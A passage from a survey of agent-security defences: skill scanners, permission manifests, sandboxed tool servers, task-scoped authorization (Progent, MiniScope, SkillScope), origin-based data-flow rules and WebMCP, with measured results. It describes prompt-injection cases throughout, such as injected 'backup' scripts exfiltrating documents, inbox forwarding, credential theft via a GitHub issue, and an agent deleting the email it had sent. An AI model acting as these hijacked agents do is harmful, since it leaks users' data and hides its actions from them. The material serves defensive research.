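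Other evidence suggests that reading a skill's files can find real flaws. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. Three analysts confirmed 53 of the scanner's 59 findings, although this does not show how many flaws the scanner missed.

Gandhi and colleagues also looked for skills that are dangerous only together. In one example, a backup skill copies passwords and keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill from another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public website. A reviewer who checked each skill separately could approve both. The scanner found two such combinations among the 1,587 skills, including one that linked retrieving past conversations to sending Slack messages.

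### Richer manifests

The most obvious improvement is to let manifests describe more. Pandey and colleagues list four open proposals to extend the Agent Skills format with fields for credentials, environment access, capabilities and required permissions. An MCP interest group is considering six proposals to change MCP's annotations, including one from GitHub and OpenAI that would mark sensitive data and untrusted content.

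The MCP project suggests judging any new field by what a client would do differently after reading it. For example, if an annotation marked a tool as returning private data, a client could block outgoing requests for the rest of the session. A field that no client would act on is only documentation. The project also distinguishes hints, which are useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which other software has to enforce.

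*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a manifest as a contract. Each entry names a capability, such as reading a file or posting to a website, and specifies whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also limit the capability, for example to a single folder. The paper's list of capabilities is broad enough for ordinary use. In 1,260 skills from a marketplace, it covered all but one of the 1,408 references to files, websites and other resources.

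Shell commands are harder to handle because one command can do many things. Before an agent runs one, SkillGuard has a second model read the command and any scripts it calls, and infer which capabilities they need. SkillGuard then compares these with the manifest. In one test, a document-editing skill contained an attacker's instruction to run a "backup" script that sent the document to the attacker's server. The model detected that the script needed to post data to the web. The manifest did not list this capability, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

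Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills on three coding agents with small models.

| | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded when blended into the instructions | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Obvious attacks that succeeded | 36.7% | 18.0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 87.1% | 80.6% |

SkillGuard also used 24.7% more tokens on average. The drop in completed tasks came entirely from one agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, whose completion rate fell from 97.6% to 78.0%. Pan and colleagues suggest the manifests sometimes lacked a permission the task needed.

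About a fifth of the attacks still succeeded, many because they needed nothing beyond the skill's declared permissions. One used an email skill, which already had permission to send mail, to forward every message in the inbox to another address. Another replaced politically sensitive words in a document that a skill was allowed to edit. A manifest that named the permitted recipients would have stopped the first attack but not the second.

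The test also favoured manifests, because two of the researchers wrote them by hand from the safe version of each skill, and the attacks then changed only the skill. This resembles an attacker taking over an honest author's work. A malicious author would write the manifest too, and could declare the upload. On the other hand, the researchers automatically approved every declared request. They expect real users to refuse some, but the evidence on prompts suggests that this would not stop many more attacks.

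Writing manifests by hand for every skill would take a lot of work, and models do not yet write them reliably. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents often left out permissions that a task needed and added ones it did not need. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that a fixed manifest also cannot be right for every task, because a skill may need to upload a file for one request and have no reason to for the next.

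### A manifest for one skill

Pandey and colleagues use an imaginary skill that uploads reports to show how a reviewer might describe its capabilities. Suppose a similar skill, `report-upload`, tells the agent to run a Python script. The script reads a report, takes an access token from an environment variable and sends the report to a company's server. In the current format, its author might write:

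```yaml
allowed-tools: Bash(python:*) Read
compatibility: Needs Python, network access and REPORT_TOKEN
```

The first line lets the agent run any Python program without asking, and the second is free text that software cannot check. A better manifest might look like this:

```yaml
skill: report-upload
version: 1.2.0
files_sha256: 7d1f...a03e
run: python scripts/upload.py
read: reports/*.pdf
credential: REPORT_TOKEN
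send_to: reports.example
packages: requests 2.32.3
assessed_by: Example Labs, by reading the files only
```

The third line is a fingerprint calculated from the skill's files, so it changes if anyone alters a file. The manifest has to be stored separately from those files, because adding the fingerprint to them would change the fingerprint.

| Line | What a reviewer could verify | What would stay unknown |
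|---|---|---|
| `files_sha256` | The user has the same files that the assessor read | Whether the assessor read them carefully |
| `run` | The instructions call this script | What else the agent will do with its own tools |
| `read` | The script opens only PDFs in this folder | How sensitive the reports are |
| `credential` | The script reads only this variable | What else the token permits |
| `send_to` | The script contacts only this server | What the server's owner does with the reports |
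| `packages` | The skill always uses this version | Whether the version has undiscovered flaws |

The unknown in the `run` row matters most. Suppose the skill's instructions end with the sentence "If the upload fails, find another way to deliver the report." A reviewer who reads this cannot list everything an agent might do in response. One agent might email the report, and another might put it on a public file-sharing site. The manifest would omit both possibilities even though it describes the script correctly. The reviewer could ask the author to delete the sentence, but the agent might look for another way without being told to.

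Another skill could also cause a leak by saving confidential PDFs in the `reports` folder, since `report-upload` could then send them out without exceeding its manifest.

### Independent profiles and renewed consent

In the example, an outside assessor has checked the manifest. Without that check, users would have to take the author's word for what a skill does, as they did when ActiveX developers marked their own controls safe. Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or an independent assessor work out a skill's capabilities from its files and publish them as a profile, with the evidence and any uncertainties. The assessor would sign the profile and tie it to the version inspected. The researchers have not built or tested such a system.

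A signature would show who issued the profile and that nobody had changed it. The assessor could still be wrong, but the profile would at least describe what the skill can do, whereas an Authenticode signature only identified a control's publisher.

Marketplaces could produce such profiles for skills because they already have the files. An MCP server running on its author's computer is harder to assess, since the author can change the code without anyone seeing it. The public MCP registry could store a fingerprint of each server's tool definitions, which would reveal changes to those definitions but not to the code behind them.

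Even a skill's fingerprint covers only the files that come with it. In the study, 99% of the 2,871 skills that declared outside dependencies, such as software packages, left at least one without a fixed version. The code that such a skill runs can change while its fingerprint stays the same.

Profiles could also specify when software should ask for consent again, as Chrome does when an extension's update adds certain permissions. Claude Code, by contrast, starts using an edited skill in the middle of a session. It also syncs skills from the user's claude.ai account, checking for changes about every ten minutes while someone is working. This would deliver a harmful edit as quickly as a repair.

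If each version had a profile, the agent's software could compare the old and new profiles and ask the user only if something had been added, such as a second server in `send_to`. Asking after every edit would produce far too many prompts. But some harmful changes would not trigger a question. The postmark-mcp update, for example, needed no new permission, so only a profile that listed the permitted recipients could have exposed it. Authors could also declare broad access at the start to avoid later questions, as some extension developers may do.

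### Logs and revocation

Reviewers will miss some dangerous skills, so users also need a way to find out what happened and to withdraw a skill. Researchers have paid little attention to either. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers, most of them on agent security, and found plenty of work on attacks and benchmarks but little on running agents safely after deployment or revoking their capabilities. Only three of the papers were audits, and two were about operations.

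A log of tool calls may not explain much by itself. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that reads hidden instructions in a GitHub issue, sends the user's cloud credentials to an attacker and deletes the project's history. The log would show only calls that each looked legitimate. An investigator would also need to know what the agent had read just before each call, which version of which skill was active, what credentials the agent used and whether a person, a rule or a model had approved the call. Pan and colleagues suggest that the software that checks a skill's permissions could also record which data the skill accessed and under what policy.

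The log needs protection from the agent, because an agent with a shell could alter a log stored as an ordinary file in the user's account. In LayerX's attack, Claude deleted the email it had sent. A copy on another computer would be safer, but it might contain private messages and documents, so someone would have to limit who can read it.

Claude Code has a limited form of central revocation for skills that it synchronises from claude.ai. If a user turns off a skill there, or an organisation turns off all skills, Claude Code removes the affected skills from the computer at a later check. But a computer that cannot reach claude.ai keeps loading the skills it has already downloaded. Deleting a personal or project skill does not remove its instructions from a conversation that has already loaded them, so the agent might keep following them.

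Skills that people copy from a marketplace are harder to revoke. The marketplace can take down the listing, but it has no control over the copies, as with postmark-mcp. The closest equivalent to Microsoft's kill bit would be a shared list of blocked fingerprints that agents check before they load a skill. An attacker could evade the list by changing one character in a file, so it would have to block publishers as well. Blocking a skill would not cancel an access token it had already stolen, so the user would have to cancel the token at the service that issued it.

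### Who could check a built-in agent?

A reviewer can read the files in a skill's folder. But Comet's command interface and Claude Desktop's browser manifests were parts of finished products, which no marketplace had to examine. Security researchers can still inspect any part of an agent that runs on the user's computer, as outsiders did in both cases.

Operating system makers could check the same parts more systematically. Hanff used macOS file labels to help trace the manifests, and the system could also notify the user whenever an application connects itself to a browser.

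None of these people can see what happens on the vendor's servers. A vendor can also change what an installed program does by switching features on or off remotely. Claude Code, for example, synchronises skills only in sessions that fetch such settings from Anthropic. Two people running the same version may therefore have agents with different capabilities.

Only the vendor, or an auditor it cooperates with, can check this part. The auditor would need the source code, the version that users received, the remote settings and the tool definitions sent to the model, and would have to repeat the audit after significant updates. If the vendor paid for the audit and could stop its publication, users would have little reason to trust a favourable result. Large customers could insist on better audit terms in their contracts, but individual users would need a regulator or a consumer organisation to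 negotiate for them.

A published tool list would make outside checks easier, because researchers could test the installed software against it. If Perplexity had published one for Comet, SquareX could have checked whether the list included the command interface, and the two companies would have had less to dispute about what users knew.

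## How can an agent's capabilities be limited?

An accurate tool list helps people judge an agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do. To limit the agent, something has to refuse its requests. A vendor can train the model to refuse, but an attacker who fools the model also gets past its refusals, so limits in the software around the model are more dependable. The broadest limits put the agent on a separate computer, and the narrowest restrict one argument of one tool call. Broad limits are easier to build and check, while narrow ones leave the agent more useful but require someone to work out what each task needs.

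### A browser without the user's logins

Trail of Bits recommends running an agent's browsing tools in a separate browser instance or a minimal, sandboxed browser engine. This second browser has none of the user's cookies, history or stored data, so the agent isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. If a malicious page gets the agent to visit the user's bank's website, the agent sees only a login form.

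Isolation does less to protect the conversation. If a user pastes a confidential contract into the chat, a malicious page could still get the agent to send out part of the contract in a web address.

The main drawback of giving an agent a separate browser is that it can't work in the user's accounts. Trail of Bits suggests that users log in again inside the agent's browser when a task requires it. This is inconvenient, but someone who logs in to one shop exposes only that shop, not their webmail. The browser that Anthropic built into Cowork is also separate by default.

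An agent with a shell needs stronger isolation, because the user's ordinary browser profile is a folder on the same disk. Some projects therefore run an existing agent inside a restricted environment. Pirch and colleagues tested one of these, Nvidia's NemoClaw, along with three other agents. Several of the agents' protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents checked file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over the text processing might also be able to disable the checks. Pirch and colleagues believe established operating system techniques could fix many of these flaws, but for now users need detailed knowledge to configure such agents safely.

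*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves the checks into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent runs in a compartment with channels only to the functions its task needs. These channels are object capabilities, the kind of reference that Hardy proposed after the Tymshare incident.

### Enforced permissions for tool servers

MCP servers on a user's computer typically run with all the privileges of the user's account. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) adapted Android's permission model to restrict these servers. They collected 16 uses of agents from published papers, matched each with Android permissions and compared the result with macOS's permission model. They dropped permissions that make sense only on a phone, such as access to body sensors, and added ones that desktop programs need, such as reading environment variables.

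AgentBound sets a server's permissions in two steps. The developer's manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files or connecting to the network. When the agent starts the server, the user approves specific permissions within that list, such as access to one folder or one web address. The server then runs in a container that has only the approved permissions. Unlike the `allowed-tools` line in an agent skill, this manifest restricts what the software can do.

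Suppose an agent writes documentation using one server to read code and another to fetch web pages. An attacker alters a tool description to instruct the agent to erase the contents of every file it reads and send them to another site. Even if the agent obeys, both actions fail because the first server can only read the code and the second can contact only the documentation site.

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 models to write manifests for 296 popular servers, and report an accuracy of 80.9%. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers, of whom 71 did not reply and four were still discussing the manifest. The accuracy figure is based on only the other 21 developers, of whom 17 accepted the manifest and four rejected it.

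The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated versions agreed with these on 787 of 816 yes-or-no entries, or 96.5%. This figure makes the generator look better than it is, because most servers need only a few capabilities, so many of the correct entries are an easy "no". Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most errors left out a capability, which a developer would probably notice because part of the server would stop working.

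AgentBound was much better at stopping attacks that needed extra access than attacks that used permitted access. Of four malicious servers from a public dataset, it stopped two that secretly changed the web address they contacted. It did not stop a time-zone server whose description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments, or an attack through a database that the server was allowed to use. In tests on ten deliberately vulnerable servers, it stopped the attacks on six and some on a seventh.

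The container delayed server startup by about 90 to 430 milliseconds and added less than a millisecond to each operation. Users are unlikely to notice either delay, since the model takes far longer to answer.

More than 80% of the 296 servers needed network access and almost three-quarters needed to read files, so these general capabilities do little to distinguish one server from another. Most of the protection comes from naming the exact folder or address, and the user has to approve those choices. AgentBound installs a server's package before it applies the network limits, so malicious code that runs during installation could contact any site. A container on the user's computer can't restrict a server that runs on its author's machine.

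### Limits that depend on the task

A container gives a server the same permissions for every request, a weakness that *SkillScope* also found in fixed manifests. *SkillScope* defines an action as over-privileged if the request does not authorise it or the agent could complete the task without it. An example is uploading a report when the user asked only for a local summary.

To find such actions, SkillScope maps the steps in a skill's instructions and scripts, and a model writes user requests that would trigger them. SkillScope runs the skill twice for each request, once normally and once without the suspicious action. A model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still met the user's goal.

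The researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, half of them over-privileged. SkillScope identified 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged six of the others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found, was 94.53%. Among 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, it found 6,590 (9.6%) that went beyond what at least one task required. In 84% of these, the skill's written instructions led to an excessive action, so a reviewer who checked only the scripts would miss many of them.

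SkillScope then rewrites the skill to attach a condition to each excessive action, such as uploading only when the user asks. This reduced the number of times an action exceeded a task from 472 to 54. The rewritten skills completed all 249 legitimate tasks in the test, while skills with the actions removed completed only 144.

However, SkillScope writes these conditions into the skill's instructions, so the model still has to interpret and obey them. In some of the remaining failures, the agent overlooked a condition among other text. A prompt injection might also lead it to conclude that the user had asked for an upload. SkillScope appears to have been tested on the same tasks it used to derive its conditions, so it might do worse on new requests. These weaknesses make it less convincing as a way to prevent excessive actions than as a way to find them.

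*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) enforces limits for each task in ordinary code. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack, so a model proposes rules for reading mail and sending Slack messages. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent allows messages only to that name. If the agent follows an instruction in one of the emails to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email.

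An attacker might also fool the model that proposes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that uses logic to check whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones did not. Progent applies narrower rules automatically and requires approval for broader ones. In tests, only 6% of rule updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%, also with little effect on completed tasks.

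In these tests, Progent automatically approved every broader rule to simulate a careless user. The results therefore do not depend on people answering prompts well, but the solver's check also could not stop anything. The low attack rates mostly show that the model writing the rules was hard to fool. In a separate test with a careful human reviewer, no attacks succeeded, but many users are less careful. *Bounded Agents* (2026) later reran Progent with handwritten rules and also observed no successful attacks. Under attack, its agents completed 88.5% of office tasks but only 59.7% of banking tasks.

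*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works out which permissions a task needs without leaving the decision to a model. Services such as Gmail and Slack already divide access into OAuth scopes, which are bundles of permissions that an outside program can request. MiniScope determines which scopes cover each tool call in the agent's plan, calculates a minimal set and asks the user to approve any that are new. In the paper's tests, proprietary models given this job found the minimal set only 70–83% of the time.

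A task may have more than one minimal set of permissions. Suppose an assistant can find the time of a meeting in either the calendar or the invitation email. Permission to read either one is enough, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses a cost model to choose among the remaining options and that its authors do not discuss whether the best choice is unique. In this example, the costs would determine whether the assistant gets access to the user's mail.

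| | Progent | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Tools and their arguments | OAuth scopes |
| Who or what chooses the limit | A model proposes rules | A calculation from the agent's plan |
| How often it asks for approval | 6% of rule updates | 18–60% of requests in simulated Gmail use |
| Security result | Attack success fell to 1.0% on AgentDojo | Not measured |
| Completed tasks | Little change | Not measured |
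| Added delay | Not compared here | 1–6% |

Progent has better evidence than MiniScope, because Zhu and colleagues measured how minimal MiniScope's permissions were, how much delay it added and how much effort it required from users, but not how often attacks succeeded or tasks were completed. Progent's limits are also narrower. If a task involves sending mail to Alice, Progent can restrict the recipient to Alice, while a MiniScope scope that allows sending mail covers every recipient. MiniScope's advantage is that an attacker can't change its limits by fooling a model that writes rules.

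### Making the agent consider privilege

Progent and MiniScope limit an agent after it has chosen a tool or made a plan. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, an October 2026 proposal, would also let the part of the agent that chooses its actions compare how much authority each option requires. It cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

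Under this proposal, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. The planner sees how much of the budget each permission would use and can return a permission early to save budget. If the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed.

The cost rises with a permission's power and with the danger of what the agent has already handled. In the paper's example, reading has a power of 1 and writing a power of 3. The danger comes from the three conditions that together let a stranger steal mail from the email assistant: untrusted text, private data and an outside channel. Then

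cost per minute = multiplier × total power of borrowed permissions

where the multiplier is 1.5 if one of the three conditions is present and 3 if two are. The system refuses any request that would bring in the third, whatever the budget.

| What a coding agent that reads public bug reports wants to do | Conditions present | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Read code in a public repository | Untrusted text | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
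| Read and write that code | Untrusted text, outside channel | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Read a private repository | Untrusted text, private data | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Read a private repository, then write to a public one | All three | Refused |

To fix a bug, the agent could borrow read and write permissions together for 20 minutes at a cost of 240 units. If it instead borrows read permission first, adds write permission only after finding the fault, and returns both after the repair, the task costs 93 units. This total includes a small surcharge for repeated requests, which makes it expensive for a hijacked agent to collect permissions one at a time.

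In the paper's simulated attack, a malicious bug report leads the agent to collect private code and try to publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the system blocks it from publishing anything. The block remains after the agent loses that access, because the private code may still be in its context.

This rule also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository. The guarantees hold only if every route to the user's data passes through the system that issues permissions, so a password left on the computer would undermine them. No one has tested whether planners would respond to the costs. They might ignore them, or save budget by leaving tasks unfinished. The refusals and the budget would apply even then, because they do not depend on the planner's cooperation.

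### Rules on where data can go

The proposal's ban on combining three conditions restricts data flow. Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that extends the same-origin policy. The browser would list the origin of every page and attachment that enters the chat, counting each file as a separate origin. The number of origins on the list would determine where the agent could send requests.

| Origins in the chat | Requests the agent may make |
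|---|---|
| None | To any site |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

Before the agent has loaded anything in a chat, it can open any site. Suppose it opens the user's webmail. The mail site is now the chat's only origin, so the agent can open more messages. If a stranger's email contains instructions to open a web address on another site with a private message in it, the browser blocks the request. If the user then attaches a PDF, the chat has two origins and the agent can make no further requests, because the browser can't determine whether the mail or the PDF prompted the next one.

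The same rule makes ordinary comparison shopping almost impossible. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest kettle at two shops. After opening the first shop's site, the agent can't open the second's, because it has a different origin. If the user opens both pages and adds them to the chat, the agent can compare the prices. But the chat then has two origins, so the agent can't check delivery costs or place an order.

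Trail of Bits would treat search results as coming from several origins and allow a search only when the chat has no origins. The agent could read the results but not open any of them in the same session, so searching the web first would not help.

The rule blocks these harmless requests because it is based only on where text came from, not on whether any of it is private. The elastic proposal would allow an agent to compare prices without logging in, since the task involves no private data, but it depends on someone labelling private data correctly. The stricter rule requires only the origins, which browsers already track.

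Even the stricter rule would allow some leaks. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, whose agent then collected contact names or parts of other messages. An agent with a tool for interacting with the page could send these to the attacker through Instagram's own chat, so the data would never leave the one permitted origin. The rule also doesn't protect what the user types to the agent. If the first page the agent opens is malicious, the agent could still include that text in requests to the page's site. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs more research.

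### Narrow interfaces for agents

Agents might need less general control over web pages if websites offered them specific functions, much as standard web interfaces replaced plugins. WebMCP, a proposed standard, lets a page register tools that an agent in the browser can call. Google (2026) gives `checkout` and `filter_results` as examples. Each tool has a defined purpose and input format, so the agent doesn't have to guess what a button does. By default, embedded frames from other sites can't register tools.

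Google's Chrome team launched an early preview of WebMCP on 10 February 2026, according to the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group. Websites can test WebMCP with their visitors in a trial that began with Chrome 149. The trial runs through version 156, according to *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026). Microsoft ran a trial in Edge with a listed expiry date of 17 November. In October, Google still described WebMCP as a proposal that might change. WebMCP's developers had already moved its main programming interface that year, which left most tutorials out of date.

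WebMCP does not yet limit agents, because it adds a new way to use a page without removing the old one. A hijacked agent that can still click and type anywhere can ignore the site's tools. An agent restricted to WebMCP tools could take far fewer actions, but it would be useless on any site without such tools.

The tools also carry risks. The page supplies their names and descriptions, so a malicious page can use them to mislead an agent. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested such attacks with and without defences. Even with the defences on, the agent still called the attacker's chosen tool in most attempts, but limits outside the model prevented any data from reaching the attacker.

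*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes another problem, which arises because many modern sites change views without loading a new page. Tools from the previous view can remain available, and an agent might call one that no longer fits what the user sees. The paper proposes that the browser record who owns each tool, so that other scripts cannot register or remove tools in the owner's name. Claude in Chrome lacked this kind of check when it accepted messages from any script on claude.ai.

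### What limits cost in completed tasks

A common objection to all these limits is that people use agents for open-ended tasks. If users could list every step in advance, they could often write an ordinary program instead. An agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another website or file, which a limit set at the start would block.

Tests that measure task completion partly support this objection. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that allowed only listed actions on simulated banking tasks. With two current models, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%, because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. No attacks succeeded even without the gateway, so in this test it only made the agents less useful. It did block seven tool calls that models made on an attacker's behalf. The test had only 20 cases per condition, too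 few to show much about rare attacks.

SkillGuard's manifests also prevented some tasks from being completed, though fewer. Removing excessive actions from skills in the SkillScope test disrupted far more, leaving only 58% of legitimate tasks working. Progent, which can add permissions during a task, had little effect on task completion. The tests used different tasks, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they suggest that limits block less legitimate work when the agent can obtain a permission nobody anticipated.

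Defences that try to recognise malicious text can reduce task completion even more. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one filter, PIGuard, with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every attack in a fixed set but reduced the share of tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. When AutoDojo generated new attacks, 8.2% succeeded.

These tests probably underestimate how much limits would hinder open-ended work. Shi and colleagues attribute part of Progent's success to AgentDojo's many tasks with clearly defined goals. A request to "sort out my travel for next month" gives a model writing the rules much less guidance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should also measure wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users, because the field has no agreed way to evaluate such limits.

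However, open-ended tasks, for which limits are hardest to set, are also the most dangerous. AutoDojo divided banking tasks into three groups according to how much the user left to the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases in the most open group, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user had specified everything. A reasonable compromise would be to let an agent explore freely without the user's logins, but require specific permission before it pays, publishes or deletes anything.

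### Harm within the task's own authority

These limits can restrict an agent to the authority its task needs, but they can't ensure that it uses that authority well. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in AgentBound, and Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope's guarantees don't cover attacks that stay within a granted scope. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. They considered these attacks unrealistic because anyone who controlled the hotel information could change it, and even a person could not tell.

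Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, but a fraudster has sent a convincing copy with a different account number. The agent needs to read the email, log in to the bank and pay someone it has never paid before. A container would allow connections to both services, and rules written for the task would allow a payment to the account on the invoice. The extended same-origin rule would block the payment, but it would also block payment of the real invoice, because the task involves both the mail site and the bank. A cap on payments would reduce the loss. To prevent the fraud, someone would have to notice that the account number was not the plumber's.
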